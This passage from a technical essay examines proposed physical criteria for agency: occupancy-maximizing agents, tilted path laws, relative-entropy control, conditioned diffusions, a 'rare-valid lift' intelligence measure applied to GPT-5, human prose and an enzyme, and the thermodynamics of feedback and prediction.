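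Suppose an agent is at a fork between a deadly trap and a safe room where two actions are always available. We set $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, as in most of the experiments, so that only the entropy of actions counts and the agent has no explicit goal of surviving. The value of the room satisfies $V = \ln 2 + \rho V$, which gives 6.93 for $\rho = 0.9$. The exponential term for the trap is $e^0 = 1$, and the term for the room is $e^{0.9\times6.93} = 512$. The agent therefore walks into the trap once in 513 visits to the fork, on average. A more short-sighted agent, with $\rho = 0.5$, does so once in three.

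The calculation depends on how we list the actions. If we split each of the two actions in the room into two variants with the same effect, the room's value doubles to 13.9. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider replacing the entropy of the actions with the relative entropy between the agent's policy and a default one. This would remove the dependence on the number of actions, but with no other reward and $\beta = 0$, the agent could do no better than follow the default policy. If that policy takes each branch of the fork equally often, the agent walks into the trap half the time.

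### What the occupancy agents did

The team's first experiment used a grid with four rooms, each with a food source. The agent could move in eight directions or stay put, and it used one unit of energy every time step. Its reserve held up to 100 units, and in one set of trials each visit to a food source restored 10. Over runs of 50,000 steps, the agent moved through all four rooms. When its energy was low, it headed for food with little or no variation.

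For comparison, the team tested a random walker and a reward-seeking agent. The random walker died before exploring much of the grid. The team made the reward-seeking agent act at random often enough to match the occupancy agent's survival, and it spent most of its time near one food source.

In another experiment, a cat chased the agent, a mouse, around an obstacle. The mouse often teased the cat before leading it around the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. This mouse went clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a reward-seeking mouse went clockwise in up to 90 per cent of its circuits.

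The team also simulated a cart and pole, ending a trial if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge. The occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side, which the team calls dancing, while a reward-seeking agent kept it nearly upright. Wissner-Gross and Freer's cart also held its pole upright, although they said it too was maximizing the diversity of its future paths.

When $\beta$ was above zero, so that the entropy of states also counted, agents were attracted to a room where they moved at random whatever they did, although far-sighted agents spent less time there. In another experiment, an agent could open and close a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. When only actions counted, the fence was open about half the time. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, the agent almost always left it open, because the pet's movements then added to the entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz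 and colleagues describe this as a basic form of altruism, but the agent would have had the same reason to release an inanimate object, such as a bouncing ball.

The principle also worked in a simulated four-legged robot, for which the team had to approximate the values. Without any reward, the robot learned to stabilize itself, walk, and sometimes jump and spin. When the team gave it a limited energy supply and put it far from food, it went straight to the food and then wandered in varied directions.

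An agent that maximizes empowerment looks for a state from which it could reliably reach many others, and tends to stay there, while an agent that maximizes occupancy keeps moving. In the team's experiments, empowerment agents went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and kept the pole close to upright.

### Goal-like behaviour without a set goal

For occupancy agents, food is only a means, and it doesn't appear in the formula for their behaviour. Someone who watched them only when they were hungry would still conclude that food was their goal, because they reach it from many different starting points and change their route when a cat gets in the way, which satisfies the usual tests of convergence. To discover the mistake, the observer would have to keep watching after the agents had eaten, when an occupancy agent leaves but a reward-seeking agent stays near the food.

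A longer observation creates a different problem for convergence. A well-fed occupancy agent that starts in a known corner could later be almost anywhere in the four rooms, so the uncertainty about its position increases. It therefore scores lower on convergence than a ball rolling into a bowl, and lower than the reward-seeking agent, whose behaviour is less varied.

These agents do have a goal of a kind, since their designers gave them a quantity to maximize and decided which conditions would be fatal, including the 36-degree limit on the pole. But they have no final condition that would count as success. Anyone who tests for one will either find nothing or mistake a means for an end. They could look for a preference over whole paths instead, but one can read such a preference into any path law.

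The amount of path entropy doesn't distinguish agents from other processes either. Under the same rule, the hungry agent's path is nearly determined and the well-fed agent's path varies widely. A bacterium similarly tumbles less, and so moves more predictably, while the sugar is increasing, and the sugar it reaches lets it keep swimming and tumbling for longer. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find that the best policy in open space, with no walls and no need for food, is a random walk. An agent that can step only left or right then has 10 bits of path entropy over ten steps, the same as the undriven bead.

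The bead and the far-sighted agent differ at the fork with the trap, where the bead enters the trap half the time and the agent once in 513. But a passive bead could match the agent if the ground sloped toward the safe room steeply enough to do $6.2\,kT$ of work on it. To tell them apart, we could swap the trap and the room without changing the slope. The bead would then nearly always fall into the trap, while an agent that detected the change and recalculated its values would turn the other way.

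## Bias toward outcomes, measured against a passive baseline

A building site with builders is far more likely to contain a finished house next year than the same site without them. This suggests that another mark of agency is making some outcomes more likely than they would otherwise be. To turn this into a criterion, we have to compare the system's actual path law with a passive baseline, which we now write as $P_0$.

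The usual form for the comparison is the tilted path law that also came out of Maximum Caliber,

$$P(\gamma) = \frac{P_0(\gamma)\,e^{U(\gamma)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_\gamma P_0(\gamma)\,e^{U(\gamma)}.$$

There, $U$ was a multiple of the quantity whose average we knew. Here we interpret $U$ as a utility, a measure of how strongly an agent favours each path. For example, the biased bead's law is the fair bead's law with $U$ equal to $\ln 3$ times the number of steps to the right, so we can describe the bead as if it preferred the right.

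### Control with a relative-entropy cost

The interpretation has a basis in control theory, where the tilted law solves an engineering problem. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) describes a controller that directly chooses the probabilities of the next state. The controller minimizes the sum of two penalties. One depends on the states the system visits, and the other is the relative entropy between the chosen probabilities and the passive dynamics, which describe how the system behaves without control. The relative entropy is infinite if the controller uses a transition that the passive dynamics exclude, so it can't jump straight to its goal unless the passive dynamics allow that jump.

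Todorov's simplest example is a fair coin that costs 1 when it lands heads and nothing when it lands tails. If the controller leaves the coin alone, the average cost is 0.5. Forcing tails every time costs $\ln 2 = 0.69$. The total cost is lowest, at 0.38, when the controller biases the coin to land heads 27 per cent of the time.

Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, write the cost for whole paths. If $R(\gamma)$ is the sum of the state costs along a path, the controller has to minimize

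$$C(P) = D(P\,\|\,P_0) + \langle R\rangle_P,$$

where the relative entropy now uses natural logarithms. Let $P^* = P_0\,e^{-R}/Z$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$C(P) = \sum_\gamma P(\gamma)\ln\frac{P(\gamma)}{P_0(\gamma)\,e^{-R(\gamma)}} = D(P\,\|\,P^*) - \ln Z.$$

Relative entropy is never negative, and it is zero only when the two laws are the same. The best path law is therefore $P^*$, a tilted law with $U = -R$. Its cost is $-\ln Z$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{-R}$ over the paths of the uncontrolled system, so one can estimate the cost of optimal control by observing the uncontrolled system. *Explicit solution of relative entropy weighted control* (2012) gives the corresponding solution for general probability measures, and *A study of path measures based on second-order Hamilton–Jacobi equations* (2025) extends the equivalence to controls that depend on the system's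 past.

The relative-entropy cost is a modelling choice. Todorov considers it a sensible measure of control energy because in continuous problems it reduces to the usual cost, proportional to the square of the push. But he acknowledges that it ties the cost of control to the noise. If the amplitude of the noise halves, the cost of the same push quadruples, although a motor would use no more fuel to produce it. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), researchers have also used this kind of control as an explicit model of biological decision making, with a "base policy" as the baseline.

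If each step to the left carries a penalty of $\ln 3$, the optimal controller makes the bead three times as likely to step right as left. A slope that does $1.1\,kT$ of work per step produces the same odds. So although the derivation shows that an optimal controller produces a tilted law, observing such a law isn't enough to infer a controller.

### A utility for almost any process

In fact almost every process has a tilted path law. Suppose only that $P$ gives no weight to paths that $P_0$ excludes. Let

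$$U(\gamma) = \ln\frac{P(\gamma)}{P_0(\gamma)}$$

for every path that $P$ allows, and let $U$ be minus infinity for the rest. Then $P_0\,e^U = P$ for every path, so $Z = 1$ and the tilted law is exactly $P$. Anyone who knows the two path laws can write down a utility that fits perfectly.

For the biased bead, this recipe gives ten steps to the right a utility of 4.05 and ten to the left a utility of $-6.93$. The average utility under $P$ is the relative entropy between $P$ and $P_0$, which is 1.31 nats, or the 1.89 bits calculated earlier. The strength of the supposed preference is therefore just how far $P$ is from the baseline $P_0$. The same recipe assigns a utility to a flame in a draught, relative to a flame in still air, and to a stone on a hillside, relative to a stone on level ground.

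The condition about excluded paths rules out some processes, but for reasons that have little to do with agency. In an idealized description, a ball at rest on a level table has one passive path, staying still. If a child rolls the ball away, no utility can turn the baseline into what happened, although the child is clearly an agent. In continuous time, no utility can turn the paths of one diffusing particle into those of another that jitters more strongly, although the cause may be only warmer water. Todorov's framework has a related requirement, that control and noise must be able to cause the same transitions, and he regards it as a significant limitation.

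We could give the claim more content by restricting $U$ as Todorov does, assigning costs to states. The optimal probability of moving from $x$ to $x'$ is then proportional to $p(x'\mid x)\,z(x')$, where $p$ is the passive probability and $z$ is the desirability of the new state. For the biased bead on a line, $z$ triples every two places. If a constant force instead drives the bead around a closed ring, no suitable $z$ exists, because it would have to triple every two places and still return to its starting value after a full lap. The restriction therefore admits the bead on the line and excludes the bead on the ring, although neither is an agent. If we also include the number of completed laps in the state, the ring becomes a line and a suitable utility exists again.

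Todorov also describes a way to infer a controller's costs from the transitions it produces, which he demonstrates on a car climbing a hill. The method assumes that the transitions came from an optimal controller, so it can't establish that there is one. Maximum entropy goal-directedness restricts the choice of utilities differently, by testing how well a chosen set predicts behaviour.

### Passive paths that look steered

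A tilted path law can arise even when nothing pushes the system toward the favoured outcome. Suppose we collect many records of the fair bead and keep only those in which it finishes six places to the right of its starting point after ten steps. These paths have eight steps to the right and two to the left, so we keep 45 of the 1,024. If the bead in one of the surviving records is at $x$ after $t$ steps and finishes at $b$ after $T$, it still has $(T-t+b-x)/2$ steps to the right to come. All orders of the remaining steps are equally likely, so the probability that the next one goes right is

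$$\frac12\left[1 + \frac{b-x}{T-t}\right].$$

The bead's first step goes right 80 per cent of the time. If its first two steps go left, the next eight all go right, which looks like a response to a deadline. Its average next step is $(b-x)/(T-t)$, the remaining distance divided by the remaining time.

The continuous version is the Brownian bridge, a randomly diffusing particle conditioned on where it ends. Majumdar and Orland (2015), in *Effective Langevin equations for constrained stochastic processes*, derive its motion using a result of the mathematician Joseph Doob. Let $h(x,t)$ be the probability density that a particle at $x$ at time $t$ will be at $b$ at time $T$. Conditioning on that ending adds a drift of

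$$2D\,\frac{\partial \ln h}{\partial x},$$

where $D$ is the particle's diffusion constant. For free diffusion, the part of $\ln h$ that depends on $x$ is $-(b-x)^2/4D(T-t)$. Differentiating and multiplying by $2D$ gives

$$\text{drift} = \frac{b-x}{T-t}.$$

The diffusion constant cancels, so the drift is the same however strong the noise is. When Majumdar and Orland simulated 500 such particles travelling from $-1$ to $+1$, each path was jagged but the average was a straight line.

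Conditioned processes can also look purposeful in other ways. In *Nonequilibrium Markov processes conditioned on large deviations* (2014), a diffusing particle conditioned never to return to the origin has an outward drift of $1/x$, which is strongest near the origin, the place it seems to avoid. In *Inequivalence of nonequilibrium path ensembles* (2015), the target lies at a distance proportional to the available time. If that time is long, the drift is nearly constant, so the particle moves as if under a steady force. *Rare events of small-noise Doob conditioned processes* (2026) treats a particle in a spring-like potential with its target at the bottom. The particle quickly approaches the bottom and stays there until the deadline.

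These conditioned laws are also tilted laws. For the bead, $U$ is zero on paths that end at $b$ and minus infinity on all others. Kappen and colleagues use the same calculation for planning. In one example, four positions are arranged in a ring, and a program has to move a tower of four blocks from one position to another. It fixes the first and last configurations of a random sequence of block moves, then calculates the probability of each move given those endpoints. By following the most probable moves, it spreads the blocks out, one to a position, and then rebuilds the tower at the goal.

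The mathematics is the same for a planner that moves blocks to a target position and a clerk who discards the records in which the blocks ended up elsewhere. This kind of selection is easy to overlook. If a botanist examines only the seeds that reached an island, their flights will appear to be aimed at it. The botanist could test for this by releasing new seeds and counting all of them, because the wind won't carry seeds to the island any more often than it did before.

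### Rare-valid lift

A criterion might avoid the triviality result by counting only some departures from the baseline. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) counts increases in the probability of futures that are both rare and valid. The paper proposes this as a measure of intelligence, but if it worked, it would also show which systems steer the future.

The measure requires a baseline $P_0$, a resolution at which to group similar paths, and a set of valid paths. What counts as valid depends on the domain. It can mean physically possible, biologically viable, or coherent and relevant in the case of text. A rare-valid set $V_\delta$ is a set of valid paths with a small total probability $\delta$ under the baseline. Its lift is

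$$I_\delta = \frac{P(V_\delta) - \delta}{\delta}.$$

Chattopadhyay requires rarity because changing the odds among common futures is a weak test of a system's abilities. He requires validity because noise also produces rare events.

For the bead, let the rare-valid set contain only the path with ten steps to the right. The biased law makes this path $(3/2)^{10} = 57.7$ times as probable as the baseline does, so the lift is 56.7. A bead that always stepped right would have a lift of 1,023, the maximum for this set.

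All 1,024 paths are equally improbable under this baseline, so only the validity rule singles out the rightward path. If we declare ten steps to the left valid instead, the same bead has a lift of $-0.999$. If we can choose the valid paths after seeing the two laws, we can give a positive lift to any process that differs from its baseline. Both laws sum to 1, so if they differ, at least one path is more probable under $P$ than under $P_0$, and we can call that path valid. The measure is therefore trivial unless we fix the validity rule independently.

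### Does high lift require self-simulation?

Chattopadhyay's main theoretical claim connects lift to a system's internal model. He argues that an intelligent system has a model of the world that includes itself, so that it can simulate the results of its own actions, which he calls recursive self-simulation. The simulation's fidelity, $\Phi$, is the share of the rare-valid set, weighted by baseline probability, that it identifies as worth targeting. $\Phi$ is 1 if the simulation identifies the whole set and 0 if it identifies none of it.

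His necessity theorem has two main assumptions. A policy can multiply the probability of the valid paths that the simulation has identified by at most $\alpha_{\max}$, and it can't raise the probability of those that the simulation has missed. The total probability of the rare-valid set is then at most $\alpha_{\max}\,\delta\,\Phi + \delta(1-\Phi)$. Subtracting $\delta$ and dividing by $\delta$ gives

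$$I_\delta \le (\alpha_{\max} - 1)\,\Phi.$$

Suppose a policy can make a path at most 101 times as probable. A simulation that finds 30 per cent of the rare-valid set then allows a lift of at most 30, and a lift of 50 requires a fidelity of at least one half.

The near-sufficiency theorem assumes that the simulation contains an effective policy. This policy multiplies the probability of identified valid paths by at least $\alpha_{\min}$, and of missed ones by at least $\beta_{\min}$. Then

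$$I_\delta \ge \alpha_{\min}\,\Phi + \beta_{\min}(1-\Phi) - 1.$$

With $\alpha_{\min} = 101$, $\beta_{\min} = 0$ and a fidelity of 0.9, the lift is at least 89.9, and this lower bound approaches 100 as the fidelity approaches 1.

Both proofs are correct, but the necessity theorem assumes that a policy can't make a path more probable unless the simulation has identified it, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The bead on the slope violates this assumption, since it has no simulation and still has a lift of 56.7. The theorems also concern the lift that a system could achieve inside its own simulation, which Chattopadhyay calls intelligence potential. He treats the lift that a system produces in the world separately, so an observer who measures a high lift can't use the theorem to infer that the system has a model. The proofs also don't require the model to include the system itself.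 They use only the overlap between two sets of paths, so a model of the weather could satisfy them equally well.

The measure's connection to thermodynamics is also indirect, since the lift is a ratio of probabilities and doesn't include heat or work. Chattopadhyay proves that a high lift requires a minimum relative entropy from the baseline. For the bead, the minimum is 0.25 bits, well below the actual 1.89 bits. He also calculates an entropy penalty for favouring paths that the system misclassifies as valid, but this penalty depends on an assumed procedure for correcting the errors.

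### From Maxwell's demon to human prose

At the top of Chattopadhyay's scale is Maxwell's demon, which sorts the molecules of a gas. Suppose it lowers the entropy of the gas by $10^{-19}$ joules per kelvin, which is 7,243 times Boltzmann's constant. According to the fluctuation theorems, a passive gas is less likely to lose this much entropy than to gain it by a factor of about

$$e^{7243} \approx 10^{3146}.$$

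If the gain is reasonably likely and the demon achieves the loss almost every time, its lift is around $10^{3146}$. Chattopadhyay presents this as an estimate of scale that does not account for measurement, memory or erasure.

The number is less remarkable than it looks. A demon would reach it by moving about 10,450 molecules into the left half of a box, since each molecule contributes a factor of two. A freezer that turns a gram of water into ice in a warm kitchen far exceeds it. If the baseline is the same freezer switched off, the water's chance of freezing is less than one in $10^{10^{21}}$. The freezer needs no information about the water, and its compressor can run all the time.

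Chattopadhyay also applies the measure to text. His baseline picks at random from about $5\times10^{21}$ interpretable English sentences of 3 to 20 words, a number he takes from an estimate by Louwerse. He counts a sentence as valid if it is of exemplary human quality, with literary force, originality or similar merits. He estimates that there are $10^7$ valid sentences, based on 2,000 great works with 5,000 sentences each. A random sentence is therefore valid with probability $2\times10^{-15}$. He assumes that an expert writer produces a valid sentence almost every time, so the lift for human text is $5\times10^{14}$.

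For OpenAI's language model GPT-5, Chattopadhyay obtains $6.25\times10^{13}$, one eighth of the human figure. He compared 197 long prose samples from GPT-5, which averaged 0.74 bits of entropy per character, with 4,341 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of mostly older works, which averaged 0.77. The difference is 3 bits over a sentence of 100 characters, so he takes GPT-5 to be $2^3 = 8$ times less likely than the expert to write an exemplary sentence. Nobody judged the quality of GPT-5's sentences for this estimate.

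This step treats less predictable text as more likely to be good. The median Gutenberg book has 0.78 bits per character, so by the same formula its author would be twice as likely as the expert to write an exemplary sentence. The expert's probability is already about 1, so the author's would be about 2, which is impossible. Chattopadhyay notes that the formula omits a correction he did not estimate, and that the lifts are reliable only as orders of magnitude. Elsewhere in the paper, he warns against equating entropy with lift, because making a language model's output more random can also make it incoherent.

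The human figure depends on the assumption about the expert, not on measurements of writers. An audiobook player loaded with the same 2,000 works would also produce an exemplary sentence almost every time, so its lift would be $5\times10^{14}$ too. The bead's lift for going right at all 84 steps is even higher, at $(3/2)^{84}-1$, or about $6\times10^{14}$. But the bead does this only about three times in a hundred billion runs, so a high lift doesn't mean that a system usually produces the outcome.

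### An enzyme outscores the writers

The enzyme orotidine decarboxylase provides a test with measured rates. It removes carbon dioxide from orotidine monophosphate to make one of the building blocks of RNA. Orotic acid is the part of the molecule that loses the carbon dioxide. Radzicka and Wolfenden (1995), in *A Proficient Enzyme*, found that half of a sample of orotic acid would take 78 million years to react in water at room temperature. A textbook table from Macmillan, based on their work, gives a rate of $2.8\times10^{-16}$ per second without the enzyme and 39 per second with it, so the enzyme speeds up the reaction by a factor of $1.4\times10^{17}$. Kirck, Santagostino and colleagues (2025), in *Expected and Unexpected "Guests" at the Active Site*, still give a factor of $10^{17}$.

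Suppose the rare-valid outcome is that one particular molecule reacts within a second. This has a probability of $2.8\times10^{-16}$ in water and is almost certain in the enzyme's active site. The lift is therefore $3.6\times10^{15}$, several times the figure for expert human prose. For two molecules in two separate enzymes, the probabilities multiply and the lift is about $10^{31}$.

| Outcome | Passive baseline | Lift |
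|---|---|---|
| Biased bead takes ten steps to the right | Fair bead | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 writes an exemplary sentence (Chattopadhyay) | Random interpretable sentence | $6.25\times10^{13}$ |
| Expert human writes an exemplary sentence (Chattopadhyay) | Random interpretable sentence | $5\times10^{14}$ |
| Enzyme converts a given molecule within a second | Same molecule in water | $3.6\times10^{15}$ |
| Demon lowers a gas's entropy by $10^{-19}$ J/K (Chattopadhyay) | Unsorted gas | about $10^{3146}$ |

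The enzyme lowers the energy barrier to the reaction without foreseeing anything. The reduction is about 22 kilocalories per mole, according to *Dynamically Interacting Protein Networks Provide a Mechanism*. Like any catalyst, the enzyme speeds up a change without altering the final balance between the substances, so its lift depends on how long we wait. The lift is about $1.4\times10^{17}$ over a millisecond but only 1 over 78 million years, because half the molecules would have reacted in that time without the enzyme.

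The lift also depends more on the unaided reaction than on the enzyme. Carbonic anhydrase converts about a million molecules per second, compared with 39 for orotidine decarboxylase. But carbonic anhydrase's reaction has a half-time of only 5 seconds without the enzyme, so the enzyme speeds it up 7.7 million times. Orotidine decarboxylase's lift is some 18 billion times larger because its reaction is so slow without an enzyme.

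Chattopadhyay's validity rule doesn't exclude the enzyme, since it allows functional success as a standard and a cell needs the enzyme's product. One could exclude the enzyme because it has no self-simulation, but then that requirement would separate it from the writers, and we could apply the requirement without calculating any lift. One could also credit natural selection, which produced the enzyme, but this moves the high score to a process that most biologists don't regard as an agent either. The most consistent reply is to accept the enzyme's high score and conclude that the measure ranks effects on probabilities and can't identify agents.

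### Choosing the baseline

The enzyme's baseline rests on experiments, but even it is partly an extrapolation. A timescale of 78 million years is too long to observe directly, so Radzicka and Wolfenden heated samples in quartz tubes and inferred the rate at room temperature. For most supposed agents, it isn't even clear what to extrapolate to. *A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control* (2012) describes the passive dynamics as those of the system "left to itself (when the controller does nothing)". This definition is clear enough for a robot arm with its motors off, but less clear for a bacterium.

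Suppose a bacterium has a 60 per cent chance of being at least a millimetre further up a sugar gradient after ten minutes. An otherwise identical bacterium that can't sense sugar might have a 10 per cent chance. The lift is then 5, and it isolates the effect of sensing. A dead bacterium moves only by diffusion, typically about 20 micrometres in that time, so its chance of covering a millimetre is tiny. Measured against that baseline, the lift is more than $10^{300}$, but most of it comes from swimming. Removing the bacterium altogether can't serve as a baseline, because there would be no path to compare.

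The same problem arises with the thermostat. A room is very unlikely to stay near 20 degrees through a January night if the baseline is a heater that is off, but fairly likely to if the baseline is a heater left on at a suitable steady setting.

The choice of baseline can also determine in advance which systems count as passive. Chattopadhyay lists passive matter with a lift of zero, which follows automatically from using the matter's own dynamics as the baseline. The bead on the slope has a lift of zero if the baseline includes the slope and 56.7 if it doesn't. GPT-5 would also have a lift of zero if it were its own baseline. Chattopadhyay accepts this, and says a lift of zero means only that the system doesn't change the path law relative to that baseline, not that it lacks intelligence.

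He acknowledges that a user of the measure has to specify the baseline, the validity rule, the level of description and the resolution, and he warns that a poor baseline can inflate or suppress the lift. He says his numerical examples are meant to calibrate the measure rather than classify systems. He regards the user's choices as the conditions under which the measurement is meaningful, and doesn't consider the need for them a defect.

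The best defence of the measure is that velocity also depends on a chosen frame of reference, and physicists measure it without difficulty once they agree on one. Chattopadhyay suggests tests in which people could agree on the baseline and the validity rule beforehand, such as controllers for machines with known passive dynamics, or computer programs that count as valid if they pass a set of unit tests. An analyst who fixes both before looking at the results can't invent a goal to suit them.

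With those choices fixed, however, the baseline cancels out of any comparison between two systems, $A$ and $B$:

$$\frac{I_A + 1}{I_B + 1} = \frac{P_A(V_\delta)/\delta}{P_B(V_\delta)/\delta} = \frac{P_A(V_\delta)}{P_B(V_\delta)}.$$

The baseline still helps determine which valid outcomes count as rare, but after that the comparison depends only on how often each system succeeds. For example, Chattopadhyay's ratio of one eighth between GPT-5 and the expert writer would be the same if there were a thousand times as many interpretable sentences. The measure is therefore most reliable when it reduces to a success rate on a task that someone else has set.

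The analogy with velocity also has a limit. Exact rules convert velocities from one frame of reference to another, and the difference between two cars' velocities stays the same. No comparable rule converts the bacterium's lift of 5 into its lift of more than $10^{300}$, because the two baselines remove different parts of the bacterium. The bacterium that swims without sensing sugar is the better baseline for the question of agency, because it differs from the real one only in that its measurements of the sugar no longer affect when it tumbles.

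## Feedback and the information a system uses

A bacterium that can't sense sugar still swims and tumbles, but it has lost feedback, meaning action that depends on a measurement. The bead on a slope and the enzyme with its very large lift have no feedback. Feedback is therefore a promising way to tell agents from passive processes, and physicists have calculated how much extra work a measurement lets a system extract.

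### Maxwell's demon and Szilard's engine

The theory grew out of a puzzle in James Clerk Maxwell's *Theory of Heat* (1871). In this original version, Maxwell's demon sorts molecules by speed. It opens a door between two chambers of gas when a fast molecule approaches from the left or a slow one from the right. The right chamber warms and the left cools, although the demon does almost no work. An engine could run on the temperature difference, so the demon seems to break the second law.

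In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule moving about in a box at the temperature $T$ of its surroundings. An operator slides a partition into the middle of the box, which traps the molecule on one side, and then measures which side it is on. The partition now serves as a piston. The operator attaches a weight to it so that the molecule lifts the weight as it pushes the piston toward the empty side. When the piston reaches the end of the box, the operator removes it and starts over.

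One molecule in a volume $v$ exerts an average pressure of $kT/v$. As the volume grows from half the box to the whole box, $V$, the molecule does work

$$W = \int_{V/2}^{V}\frac{kT}{v}\,dv = kT\ln 2.$$

All of this energy comes from the heat of the surroundings. An operator who skipped the measurement would attach the weight on the wrong side half the time, and so could not gain any energy on average.

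The box returns to its initial state at the end of the cycle, but the operator's memory now contains one bit. Erasing that bit releases at least $kT\ln2$ of heat, which offsets the entire gain, so the second law holds.

### The second law with feedback

Real measurements contain errors. Sagawa and Ueda (2008), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, found a limit that allows for them. If a measurement provides mutual information $I$ about a system, in nats, then the average work one can extract is

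$$W_{\text{ext}} \le -\Delta F + kT\,I.$$

Without the last term, this is the ordinary second law, which limits the work to the drop in free energy. The last term appears because a measurement reduces the operator's uncertainty about the system by $I$. Free energy is average energy minus $kT$ times entropy, so this reduction raises the free energy available to the operator by $kT\,I$.

Suppose the measurement in Szilard's engine is wrong 10 per cent of the time. It then provides 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats. The operator shouldn't let the piston go all the way, because if the measurement was wrong, that would mean squeezing the molecule into no space at all. The best stopping point gives the molecule's supposed side 90 per cent of the box. When the measurement is right, the operator gains $kT\ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59\,kT$. When it is wrong, the operator loses $kT\ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61\,kT$. The average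 is

$$0.9\times0.59\,kT - 0.1\times1.61\,kT = 0.37\,kT,$$

which is exactly the limit.

In *Minimal Energy Cost for Thermodynamic Information Processing* (2009), Sagawa and Ueda showed that measuring and clearing the memory together take at least $kT\,I$ of work. They also found the term that the Jarzynski equality needs when someone adjusts the force in response to measurements:

$$\left\langle e^{-(W-\Delta F)/kT\,-\,I}\right\rangle = 1,$$

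where $W$ is the work done on the system and $I$ is the information gained in each run.

These results provide a physical sign of feedback. If a system in contact with a single heat bath yields more work than its drop in free energy, something must be using information about it. But feedback can be present without this sign. By England's estimate, an *E. coli* bacterium gives off about $10^{-12}$ watts, which is more than the minimum heat released by erasing 300 million bits a second, so the information it gathers about sugar has no visible effect on its total energy use.

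### Lifting a bead with measurements

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010) tested the theory in *Experimental demonstration of information-to-energy conversion and validation of the generalized Jarzynski equality*. They attached a pair of plastic beads, each about 0.3 micrometres across, to a glass surface so that the pair could rotate in water. Electric fields gave the pair an energy landscape like a spiral staircase, with barriers a few $kT$ high. Collisions with water molecules usually moved the pair down the staircase but sometimes up.

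A camera recorded the pair's position every 44 milliseconds. If the pair had moved far enough up, a computer shifted the electric field to put a barrier behind it. Otherwise, the computer left the field alone. The pair climbed the staircase, although no force pushed it up.

When the computer shifted the field 1.1 milliseconds after the measurement, the pair's free energy rose by an average of $0.062\,kT$ more per cycle than the work done on it. Each measurement provided about 0.22 nats of information, because the pair was usually not in the region that triggered a shift. The efficiency was therefore $0.062/0.22$, or 28 per cent. With longer delays, the gain disappeared because the pair had time to slip back before the barrier arrived.

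The 28 per cent figure doesn't include the energy the equipment used. In 44 milliseconds, a 100-watt computer uses 4.4 joules, more than $10^{22}$ times the pair's gain. The experiment shows that feedback can do what the theory allows, but the beads didn't acquire a goal. Toyabe and colleagues chose the direction, and they could have sent the pair down the stairs faster by changing one rule in the program.

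### Information flow in molecular motors

Cells have no operator who measures first and acts afterwards. Horowitz and Esposito (2014), in *Thermodynamics with Continuous Information Flow*, extended the accounting to two parts, $X$ and $Y$, that continually influence each other. They assumed that only one part changes at any instant, so that every change in the mutual information between the parts comes from one or the other. Suppose changes in $Y$ create mutual information at a steady rate $\dot I$ and changes in $X$ use it up at the same rate. If $\dot S_X$ and $\dot S_Y$ are the rates at which each part's changes raise the entropy of the surroundings, then

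$$\dot S_Y \ge k\dot I, \qquad \dot S_X \ge -k\dot I.$$

$X$ can therefore cool its surroundings and seem to break the second law, but $Y$ must dissipate at least enough to compensate. At 10 bits of information per second, $X$ could turn up to $6.9\,kT$ of heat into work every second.

In *Insights from an information thermodynamics analysis of a synthetic molecular motor*, Amano, Esposito and colleagues (2022) applied this accounting to an artificial motor in which a small molecular ring moves around a larger one. A chemical fuel attaches bulky groups to the large ring, and these groups block the small ring's path. They attach more readily at places the small ring has left, so their positions contain information about where it is. Random collisions move the small ring in both directions, but a block tends to form behind it, much like the barrier in Toyabe's experiment. Amano and colleagues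 found that free energy passes from the chemical reactions to the motion partly as energy and partly as information.

The motor therefore acts as a Maxwell's demon without a camera, computer or operator. It also shows that feedback isn't sufficient for agency. In this accounting, a measurement is only a change in one part that depends on the state of another, which can happen within a single molecule. One could call the motor a minimal agent, but then "agent" would also apply to a great deal of chemistry.

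### Memory that doesn't predict

A bacterium swimming toward sugar needs information about where the sugar will be when it arrives, and old information may no longer be useful. *Thermodynamics of Prediction* (Still, Sivak and colleagues, 2012) shows that keeping useless information dissipates energy. The paper considers a system whose state $s_t$ responds to a changing signal $x_t$, as a compass needle responds to a changing magnetic field. The system's memory is the mutual information between $s_t$ and the present signal, and its predictive information is the mutual information between $s_t$ and the signal's next value.

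When the signal changes, it does work on the system. Some of this raises the free energy, and the rest is dissipated work. The average energy terms cancel, leaving only the change in uncertainty about the system once the signal is known:

$$W_{\text{diss}} = kT\left[H(s_t\mid x_{t+1}) - H(s_t\mid x_t)\right] = kT\left[I(s_t;x_t) - I(s_t;x_{t+1})\right].$$

The dissipated work is thus $kT$ times the part of the memory that doesn't predict the next value. The system can dissipate more as it settles after each change, so this is a lower limit on the total dissipation.

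Suppose a signal has two values and a system always stores the present one. If the next value is random, the stored bit doesn't help predict it, and the system wastes at least $0.69\,kT$ per step. If the signal changes on only 10 per cent of steps, 0.53 bits of the stored information are predictive, and the minimum waste falls to $0.33\,kT$ per step. The minimum is zero if the signal never changes.

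*Optimal finite-time statistical inference* addresses the related problem of revising a belief. Revision also takes work, because the new belief must be written into a physical memory.

The formula describes the energy a system dissipates by failing to predict, but not whether the system will get better at predicting, so it doesn't show that thermodynamics favours systems that predict. It also applies to the compass needle, whose direction predicts the magnetic field as long as the field changes slowly. A system that ignores the signal altogether avoids this dissipation too, because it stores no information about the signal.

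### Ganesh's minimally dissipative systems

Ganesh, an engineer, proposed in an essay that an open system with limited complexity will learn and infer if it dissipates as little as possible when driven from outside. The system can't store everything because its complexity is limited, so it has to keep what helps it predict.

His model of an intentional system has a part that senses and a part that acts, which he compares to regions of the brain. In its hierarchy, higher levels predict the activity of lower ones, which send back the prediction errors. A high-level prediction might correspond to winning a basketball game, and a lower-level one to throwing the ball. He regards the high-level predictions as the system's intentions. The system's sense of agency comes from simultaneously representing the throw and the sight of the ball being thrown.

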